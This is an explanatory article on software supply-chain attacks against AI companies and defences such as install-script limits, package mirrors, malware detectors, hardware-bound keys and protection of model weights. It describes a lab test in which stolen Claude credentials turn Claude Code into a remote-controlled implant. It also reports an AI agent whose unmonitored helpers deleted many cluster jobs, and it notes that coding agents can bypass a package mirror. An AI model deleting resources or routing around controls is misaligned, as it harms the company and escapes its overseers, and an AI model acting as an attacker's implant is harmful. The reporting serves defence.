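Guo and colleagues studied 6,420 malicious npm packages and found that 72% abused install scripts. In 21% of the packages, the whole attack was in the package's description file. The other 28% ran their code in some other way, and that share will probably grow as attackers adapt. The change is easy to make because, as OpenSourceMalware points out, a compromised library can run inside the application that uses it.

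Python's developers have designed a replacement for the path files that run code at startup. In the new format, a package lists the functions to run instead of including lines of code, according to Bite Code's *What's up Python?* (2026). This makes it easier to see what will run, but a malicious package can still list its own function.

Another weakness is that developers may approve scripts without checking them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*, the researcher Paul McCarty predicted that many would do this to get their builds working. He also expected honest maintainers to adopt odd workarounds, which would make malicious packages harder to pick out. He may be right about some developers, but an approval list still helps them. According to Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts*, a self-spreading worm typically adds an install script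 to a package that never had one. That package would not be on the list, so the developer would at least have to decide whether to approve the script. The list gives no protection if the attacker takes over a package that already has approval.

To stop malicious code that runs later, a system has to limit what each package may do. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) does this for JavaScript programs that run on servers. It records which of seven kinds of access each package needs, such as files, the network or starting other programs, and blocks anything else. It stopped 66 of 67 known attacks and added less than a millisecond to each request. Developers had to review fewer than one permission per update on average. The limits help less when a package already needs broad access. For example, a model gateway has to read API keys and send web requests, which is most of the access needed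 to steal credentials.

### Internal mirrors and firewalls

A company can put a mirror or proxy between its machines and the public registries, and let through only what its rules allow, instead of configuring every machine. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy that holds back new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. In its first twelve days, the proxy refused 71 downloads, or about six a day. Those that Jurković examined were normal releases of popular tools.

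GitHub announced a similar service in October 2026. It blocks known malware, packages with critical vulnerabilities and brand-new versions before they reach a laptop, a build or a coding agent, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026). Companies can choose how long new versions stay blocked.

A mirror works even if a laptop has an old package manager or the wrong settings. This would have mattered at OpenAI, where the two infected devices had not yet received the new settings. But a company that uses a mirror also has to block direct access to the public registries. Otherwise a developer, or a coding agent trying to get around a failed installation, can bypass the mirror.

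Some companies have a person approve every package, but coding agents are making this impractical. The security company Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026). That is about 16 each working day. Only automatic rules based on release age and known malware can realistically handle that many.

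If a mirror saved a malicious release before anyone discovered it, the mirror may keep supplying that release after the public registry has removed it, so the company must also delete the mirror's copy. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers will turn to private registries as public ones get harder to abuse. A single malicious package in a company's private registry could reach every engineer there.

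### What provenance proves

A provenance attestation identifies the workflow that built a release, but it can't show that the code is harmless or that a maintainer wanted to publish it. Attestations are most useful for spotting changes between releases. Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) explains that PyPI now warns visitors when a project stops providing attestations, or when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than before. Many projects have never set up attestations, so a missing one is not suspicious in itself. Changes often have innocent explanations too, such as a renamed organization.

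pnpm can act on such changes automatically. It has an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones. If Axios published its last clean version through trusted publishing, as Datadog found, this setting would have refused the malicious 1.14.1. PyPI's warnings might similarly have drawn attention to Mistral's malicious Python release, which the attackers published outside the project's normal workflow. But a warning on a web page only helps someone who visits the page, and an automated build never does.

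These checks can fail when the attacker uses the normal workflow, as at TanStack and in LiteLLM's October release. Comparing the full repository name could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM image. It would not have helped with Tensorlake, because the malware was in the project's real repository before the real workflow published it, and a correct attestation would have named both.

Bloom found a flaw that even a careful comparison of names would have missed. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository's name but not its permanent ID. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, anyone might be able to register the old name and publish the package from there. The release would carry a valid attestation for the attacker's repository, which would have the same name as the maintainer's original one. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, averaging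 several hundred downloads a month.

Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own packages and did not know whether anyone else had used it. GitHub said it had fixed the problem, and npm now ties a new configuration to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful release. Help Net Security noted that GitHub had not made clear whether this also covered older configurations.

Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, which adds a check that attestations lack. A workflow can upload a release, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. If TanStack had used staged publishing, its maintainers would have received unexpected requests to approve the malicious releases. The control is optional, and it fails if a maintainer approves a malicious release because it looks routine.

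### How well automated detectors work

Both waiting and mirrors depend on somebody finding the malware, and the first search is usually automatic. Guo and colleagues compared 11 detection tools, some in several versions, on the same npm packages. They collected malicious packages from earlier research and public security advisories. Three experts then removed 1,367 that were mislabeled or weren't clearly malicious, which left 6,420 malicious releases. For comparison, they used 7,288 popular packages with no known malware.

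The table shows five of the tools. The numbers of false alarms for GuardDog, SAP and SocketAI follow from the published rates.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious releases caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 6,234 (86%) |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 108 (1.5%) |
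| GuardDog | Rules that trace data from sensitive sources to the network | 89.9% | About 180 (2.5%) |
| SAP, decision-tree version | Machine learning on the package's statistics | 65.6% | About 5 (0.1%) |
| SocketAI | A language model reviews the code alone | 44.4% | About 50 (0.7%) |

The differences arise because harmless and malicious packages use the same functions, such as those that read files or contact a server. Packj flags nearly everything that could do harm, while SAP flags only packages that closely resemble its training examples. IntelGuard caught about twice as much malware as SocketAI. Both used the same language model, but IntelGuard also gave it examples of known malware. Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from a published description, so the security company Socket's commercial service may do better.

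Even IntelGuard's low false-alarm rate would be a burden in practice, because malicious packages are far rarer than they were in the test, where they made up nearly half of the packages. Suppose 10,000 new releases include 10 malicious ones. At the rates in the table, IntelGuard would catch 9 of them and flag about 150 harmless releases, so one alarm in 17 would be real. The real proportion might be higher, because the popular packages in the test set off more false alarms than ordinary ones do. Either way, a person has to check the alarms before a registry removes anything, and a waiting period gives that person time.

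The test has the same selection problem as the table of exposure windows, because it includes only malware that somebody had already found. Its results are also less relevant to the attacks on AI companies than the overall scores suggest. The researchers classed only 232 of the malicious packages as stealing credentials such as SSH keys and tokens. This behavior was among the hardest for the tools to detect, because ordinary login libraries use the same functions.

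Some detectors also become less effective over time. The decision-tree version of SAP caught 87% of the malicious packages published in 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. The malware had become simpler and looked more like ordinary code. Four-fifths of the malicious packages were not disguised, which Guo and colleagues attribute to npm's lack of scanning before publication. If registries begin to scan every release, attackers will have more reason to disguise their code, and detection rates may fall.

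Combining tools helps if they miss different packages. The best pair, IntelGuard and a machine-learning tool called MalPacDetector, caught 97.2% of the malicious releases. GuardDog took under three seconds per package, while SocketAI took almost two and a half minutes. Guo and colleagues suggest running a fast tool on everything and a language model only on what it flags. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but if GuardDog is the fast tool, the one malicious package in ten that it misses would never reach the model.

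## Defences that limit what a stolen credential can do

Some malicious releases will get past every check and run on an engineer's laptop or a build server. The damage then depends on which credentials the malware can copy, how long they keep working and what they give access to. A thief can do much more with a permanent token saved in a settings file than with a key that cannot leave its chip.

### How a hardware-bound key works

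A hardware-bound key is a private key that stays inside a chip, so malware can't copy it the way it copies a bearer token. The chip may be part of the laptop, or it may be in a security key, a small device that plugs into a USB port. Suppose Ines, the engineer in the earlier example, uses a security key to log in to a website:

1. When she registers the device, its chip creates a private key and a matching public key. The website stores only the public key.
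2. When she logs in later, the website sends a challenge, a long random number that it has not used before.
3. Her browser passes the challenge to the chip, along with the address of the website.
4. She touches the device, and the chip uses the private key to sign the challenge and the address.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key. Only that chip could have produced the signature, so the website lets her in.

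An attacker who copies Ines's disk cannot use the copy to produce this signature, because the disk contains at most a reference to the private key or an encrypted version that only the same chip can open. An old signature will not work either, because the next login will have a different challenge. A fake login page also fails, because the signature would cover the fake page's address and the real website would reject it.

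Passkeys, which many websites now offer instead of passwords, use the same kind of signature, but not all are hardware-bound. Apple, Google and some password managers copy passkeys between a user's devices. Such a passkey still protects against fake websites, but it can be copied off the laptop.

### SSH keys, browser sessions and signing keys

An ordinary SSH key is a file in the engineer's home folder, and much of the malware in the 2026 attacks looked for such files. An engineer can instead create an SSH key inside a hardware security key. This still leaves a file in the home folder, but nobody can log in with it without the device. Because Git can use SSH, this also protects a company's private code.

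Browser sessions need a different method, because a thief who copies a login cookie can take over the session. With device-bound sessions, the browser creates a private key in the laptop's chip at login, and the website issues cookies that last only a few minutes. To get a new cookie, the browser has to return a signature from the chip. A thief can use a copied cookie on another computer until it expires but can't renew it. Device-bound sessions work only if both the browser and the website support them.

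Companies can keep the private key they use to sign software in a hardware security module, a dedicated device that they own or rent from a cloud provider. The build workflow sends the module an app's fingerprint and gets back a signature. If OpenAI had kept all its signing keys in such modules, the attackers who entered its repositories in May would have found none to copy.

A signing module does not stop an attacker who controls the build workflow from submitting malware for signing. But it can log every signature, and investigators can compare the log with the company's releases. After the Axios attack, a complete log would have been better evidence than OpenAI's argument about the order of the job's steps.

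### What malware on a live machine can still do

Malware running under Ines's account can use her hardware-bound keys without copying them. It sends a challenge to the chip, just as her own programs do, and the chip signs it. The attacker can also start a login on another computer and relay the challenge through her laptop. The attacker loses access to the keys when someone disconnects the laptop or removes the malware, but a session already opened elsewhere may continue.

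A touch requirement makes this harder because each signature needs a separate touch, so malware can't open a hundred connections while Ines is away from her desk. However, most security keys have no screen to show what the user is approving. If malware makes a request just as Ines is logging in to something else, she may approve it by mistake.

The larger weakness is that most services check the signature only at login and then issue a bearer token. An engineer can log in to GitHub's command-line program with a security key, and the program will save a token that works without the key. The LiteLLM attacker used two such tokens in October to request and approve the same release. In May, a developer of the Nx Console extension lost GitHub credentials through the same program, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026).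 The attackers could then run workflows in the extension's repository as that developer.

### Short-lived and narrowly scoped tokens

Most services still rely on bearer tokens, so a company should limit how long each token works and what it can do. Many of the stolen tokens lasted far too long. The Gheist campaign, which the security company Wiz tracked from 15 September 2026, used GitHub tokens from several earlier thefts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that one source was the Trivy compromise about six months earlier.

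Shortening a credential's lifetime helps most against attackers who wait to use it. In the October attacks on AI platforms, thieves waited days before making heavy use of the two stolen keys that Wiz tracked. Keys that lasted an hour would have expired by then. But an hour is enough time for a worm, which can use a token within seconds.

A token's scope is the set of things its holder may do. Ines needs to change one website, so her token should give access to only one repository. Developers often authorize outside services too, and those services then hold tokens of their own, which a developer's security key can't protect. StepSecurity found that some of the tokens stolen in a November 2026 attack on GitHub users belonged to the GitHub app of Fly.io, a hosting company. According to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*, these tokens let the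 attacker act as the users who had connected their accounts.

The scope of model-provider keys also matters. In November 2026, the security company Darktrace described a lab test in which its researchers used Claude credentials from a developer's compromised machine to control the coding agent Claude Code remotely. They passed instructions and results through text storage in the developer's account, and moved a 1 GB file out through the provider's file service. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* reports that a standard API key could reach the text storage, but credentials issued through OAuth, a system for granting a program limited access to an account, could not.

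Darktrace had not seen anyone use this technique in a real attack, and it did not depend on a flaw in Anthropic's platform. But the test shows that a stolen model key can give an attacker more than free use of a model. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, recommended treating such a key as seriously as a production credential. He also advised companies to use OAuth or identity federation where they can, and otherwise to use short-lived keys with narrow permissions.

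### Token brokers

Engineers will not create a new token by hand every hour, so short-lived tokens have to be issued automatically. A token broker is a service that does this on request. An engineer or workflow proves its identity to the broker, which checks the company's rules and issues a token for a particular task, such as reading one repository for an hour. If the broker needs a long-lived credential to issue tokens, that credential stays on the broker's server.

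Cloud services offer a similar arrangement called workload identity federation. Snowflake (2025), a data storage and analysis company, describes a version in which a program presents short-lived proof of identity from its cloud provider or GitHub Actions, so the customer has no Snowflake password to store or replace. Trusted publishing applies the same idea to package registries. PyPI introduced it in April 2023 and npm in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*.

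A broker or secrets manager is also a tempting target. The malicious version of Nx Console collected login tokens for HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secrets manager, and credentials from victims' 1Password vaults. Malware on an approved build server may not need to steal credentials, because it can request new tokens, as the Agent Framework malware tried to do. The broker therefore has to limit what each machine can request, and it should require a hardware-bound key when a laptop logs in.

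### Secrets in repositories and on laptops

A company can reduce the loss further by keeping credentials out of places that package code can read. Developers often forget credentials in repositories because Git keeps old versions of every file. If a developer commits a cloud key by mistake and deletes it the next day, the key is still in the project's history.

In October 2026, a campaign called GhostAction planted credential-stealing workflows in repositories, and its latest version searched their complete Git history. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* reports that the campaign affected even projects untouched for a decade. The attackers also got into one of Uber's projects because its original author's account still had write access.

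Programs can get their secrets from a secrets manager when they start, and a scanner can reject a commit that appears to contain a key. If a key does get into a repository, the company has to replace it.

An isolated development environment, either a container on the laptop or a separate machine in the cloud, similarly limits what a malicious package can steal from an engineer's laptop. The engineer installs packages there and gives the environment access to the project's files, but not to the rest of her home folder, her browser or her other projects. A malicious package can still steal the project's code and any token she has supplied for the project, but it can't read the cloud key she uses for something else.

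The isolation fails if the environment has a way out. One version of the Gheist tool used Docker, a program for running containers, to read files on the machine outside. Engineers sometimes give a container control of Docker for convenience, which can give it control of the whole machine. The TanStack malware hid in project settings that Claude Code and VS Code ran automatically, so an engineer who installed packages in a container but opened the same folder in an editor outside it could still have infected the laptop.

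### Limits on outgoing connections

A firewall can keep stolen credentials from reaching an attacker by allowing a build server to contact only the services it needs, such as the package registry and the company's cloud provider. This would have stopped the LiteLLM malware in March from sending stolen credentials to an address the attackers had registered.

In a roadmap for GitHub Actions, GitHub (2026) named unrestricted network access as one of the weaknesses that recent attacks shared. Its firewall for workflows was still in preview in July, and GitHub said the firewall recorded outgoing traffic but did not yet block any.

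Attackers can get around a list of approved destinations by using a service on the list. Gheist's workflows wrote secrets into GitHub's job logs, which the attackers downloaded through GitHub's API. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) points out that this left security teams with no outside connection to block. In the Darktrace test, all traffic went through Anthropic's normal address, which a company that uses Claude Code has to allow.

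GitHub stopped part of the Gheist campaign by holding suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. It introduced this protection on 28 July, and every public Gheist run that Wiz examined was still waiting for approval. Private repositories lack the protection, and the workflows ran there.

A company can make a stolen token useless outside its approved networks by having the service reject any request that comes from elsewhere. The attacker then has to send requests through one of the company's own machines, which is slower and easier to notice.

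### One laptop, three kinds of credential

Suppose malware runs on Ines's laptop at 10:40 and sends the attacker a copy of every credential it can read. The attacker starts going through them by hand at 13:00. The company disconnects the laptop at 15:00 and finishes revoking her credentials at 17:00. The table shows how long the attacker could reach the company's private repositories, depending on how Ines logs in to them.

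| What Ines uses | The malware copies the disk once and stops | The malware stays on the laptop until 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| A long-lived token | The copy works until 17:00, or indefinitely if the company overlooks it | The same |
| One-hour tokens, the latest issued at 10:10 | The copy expires at 11:10, before the attacker looks at it | The malware copies each new token. If the last was issued at 14:50, it works until 15:50 |
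| A hardware-bound SSH key that requires a touch, with no token on the laptop | The attacker has nothing that works | The attacker can connect only when Ines touches the key, and only until 15:00 |

With one-hour tokens, an automated attack at 10:40 would still have had half an hour, enough to copy many repositories. The table is also accurate only if Ines's laptop doesn't store a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that programs use to get new short-lived ones. If it does and the attacker can use a stolen copy elsewhere, the one-hour limit gives little protection.

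The hardware-bound key protects only the services that require it. If Ines also has a permanent token for GitHub's API in a settings file, the attacker will use that instead. In all three cases, the attacker can take any source code already on the laptop.

### Why replacing every credential can fail

An attacker can do lasting damage with a stolen credential that works for only a few minutes by using it to create another way in. This happened in the attack on GitHub users that began on 10 November 2026, which Aikido named wfx-loot after labels in the attackers' code.

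The attackers had stolen credentials for thousands of GitHub accounts. They first tested whether an account could write to a project by proposing a harmless-looking change. In some projects they then added a script that stole credentials, usually to an existing workflow. Once the script was running, they reversed the change and deleted the record of the run. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that they often did this within a minute.

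Reports of the campaign's size vary because they count different things:

- Aikido found 4,837 compromised accounts and test proposals in 61,764 repositories. About a sixth of the proposals went to repositories that the account did not own.
- SafeDep found malicious changes in 8,093 repositories between 10 November and early on 12 November. It searched only the main branches of public projects, according to *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026).
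- Aikido first confirmed that the script had run in at least 1,806 repositories, and later raised its count to 1,970.

The last count is the best guide to actual theft, though it is a minimum, because outsiders can't see what happened in private repositories.

Some workflows can exchange a GitHub OIDC token for temporary access to a company's cloud account. The script tried to use this access to make permanent changes. On Amazon's cloud, it created new long-lived keys. It also rewrote a role's trust policy, which determines who may use the role's permissions, to accept any Amazon cloud account. On Microsoft's Azure, it added federated credentials, which let workflows in the compromised repository sign in without a password.

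An attacker can still get in after the company replaces every GitHub token, cloud key and password that the workflow could read. The altered Amazon role now accepts any account, so the attacker can open an ordinary Amazon account and use the role without a stolen credential. In Azure, the attacker would need to run a workflow in the repository again, but the new passwords would not block the sign-in. According to Help Net Security, companies have to find and remove the attacker's changes one by one in every cloud account that the affected workflows could reach.

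None of the counts measures how many companies had their cloud settings changed. The script could change them only if the workflow had permission to manage cloud identities, which a workflow that just uploads a new version of a website does not need. Narrow permissions would therefore have prevented the lasting damage even where the script ran.

The missing records made the cleanup harder. A company that checked only the current files in its repositories might have found nothing wrong, since the attackers had restored them. The cloud provider's logs were a better place to look, because deleting a GitHub run does not remove their record of a new key or an altered role.

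In more than 100 repositories, the November attackers put their script into workflow files that the GhostAction attackers had planted in October and the owners had evidently not removed. Aikido thinks different attackers carried out the two attacks, so the same accounts may have been easy targets for both.

Rotation can also fail in simpler ways. Grafana missed one credential in May, and Aqua Security did not replace all of Trivy's credentials at once. Vectra AI's *The credentials were rotated. They still worked* cites CloudSEK's estimate that an automation token stayed usable for roughly 20 days after the rotation. CloudSEK described this as its own reconstruction.

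Logging in again doesn't necessarily cancel an old token. For a tool such as GitHub's command-line program, the owner should revoke the tool's whole authorization, which covers every token issued under it. Since June, GitHub has also let large customers revoke all of one user's GitHub credentials at once. That helps with the timing problem but does not undo changes in the company's cloud.

A safer recovery starts by stopping the affected workflows and cutting off every compromised identity at the same time. The security team can then search the cloud logs for keys, roles and sign-in rules created or changed since the attack began, and remove any it can't explain. It should replace the stored secrets only after that, so that the attacker can't use any remaining access to read the new ones.

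### From an employee's laptop to model weights

For a leading AI company, the worst theft would be of its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's safeguards. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, the American research organization RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers each should be able to stop:

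| RAND level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking organizations |
| 5 | Those organizations' highest-priority operations |

Anthropic has published a fairly specific list of its protections. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic described ten controls for the weights of its more capable models. Several of them would get in the way of someone who had stolen credentials from an employee's laptop:

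- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that hold weights. The most sensitive operations also fail if the request comes from outside approved networks, which is meant to make a copied token useless on the attacker's own computer.
- Employees log in with hardware security keys, and accounts with special cloud permissions have to log in again every hour.
- A second employee has to approve access to the weights.
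- Limits on outgoing data slow down any attempt to copy them.

The limit on outgoing data protects weights better than credentials because weights are much larger. A GitHub token is about 40 characters long, and no practical speed limit would stop it from leaving. Anthropic describes its weights as several terabytes. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice.

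Anthropic also allows only approved software to run on employees' devices, and says this can block malware however it arrives. This control may be less effective against malicious packages, because an engineer's laptop has to allow Python or the program that runs JavaScript, and the package's code runs inside that approved program. The control is more useful if the package then tries to start a separate program.

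In non-binding plans from October 2024 that are still on its website, Anthropic proposed requiring a hardware prompt, a written justification and another employee's approval before granting temporary access to weights (Anthropic, 2026). The LiteLLM attack showed that the approval rule works only if an attacker can't steal both employees' credentials together.

Outsiders can't tell how well the controls work. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed the same ten in its Risk Report of August 2026 but removed caveats about six of them from the public version. The same summary describes an incident on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, where an employee had given an AI agent an open-ended task. Monitoring covered neither the agent nor the helpers it started. Anthropic discovered the problem because one of them deleted a large number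 of jobs.

Protecting the weights also does not stop people from using a model with a stolen key. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labeling suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, though the contractors did not get its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

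The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND security levels for particular dangerous capabilities, rising to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security controls once a model reached the "High" capability level.

Anthropic aims to make "a strong majority" of a list of further security improvements by July 2027, according to the Frontier Safety Roadmap it updated on 19 October 2026. In its safety policy, it describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments". The company has built prototypes of isolated research environments and plans to run some models in them soon. In May, however, it doubted that fully isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It also says it can't guarantee how well its protections will work against future attackers.

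No company claims to reach RAND's highest security level. *Responsible scaling policy v3* (Anthropic, 2026), the company's February rewrite of its safety policy, cited RAND's judgment that strong protection against state attackers was "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's current protections do not cover state attackers or insiders who can get access to the systems that handle weights.

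The North Korean state group that Google blamed for the Axios attack got in by deceiving one maintainer on a video call. The controls on Anthropic's list are designed to withstand methods like that, but they may not withstand the same group if it also has an unknown software flaw to exploit.
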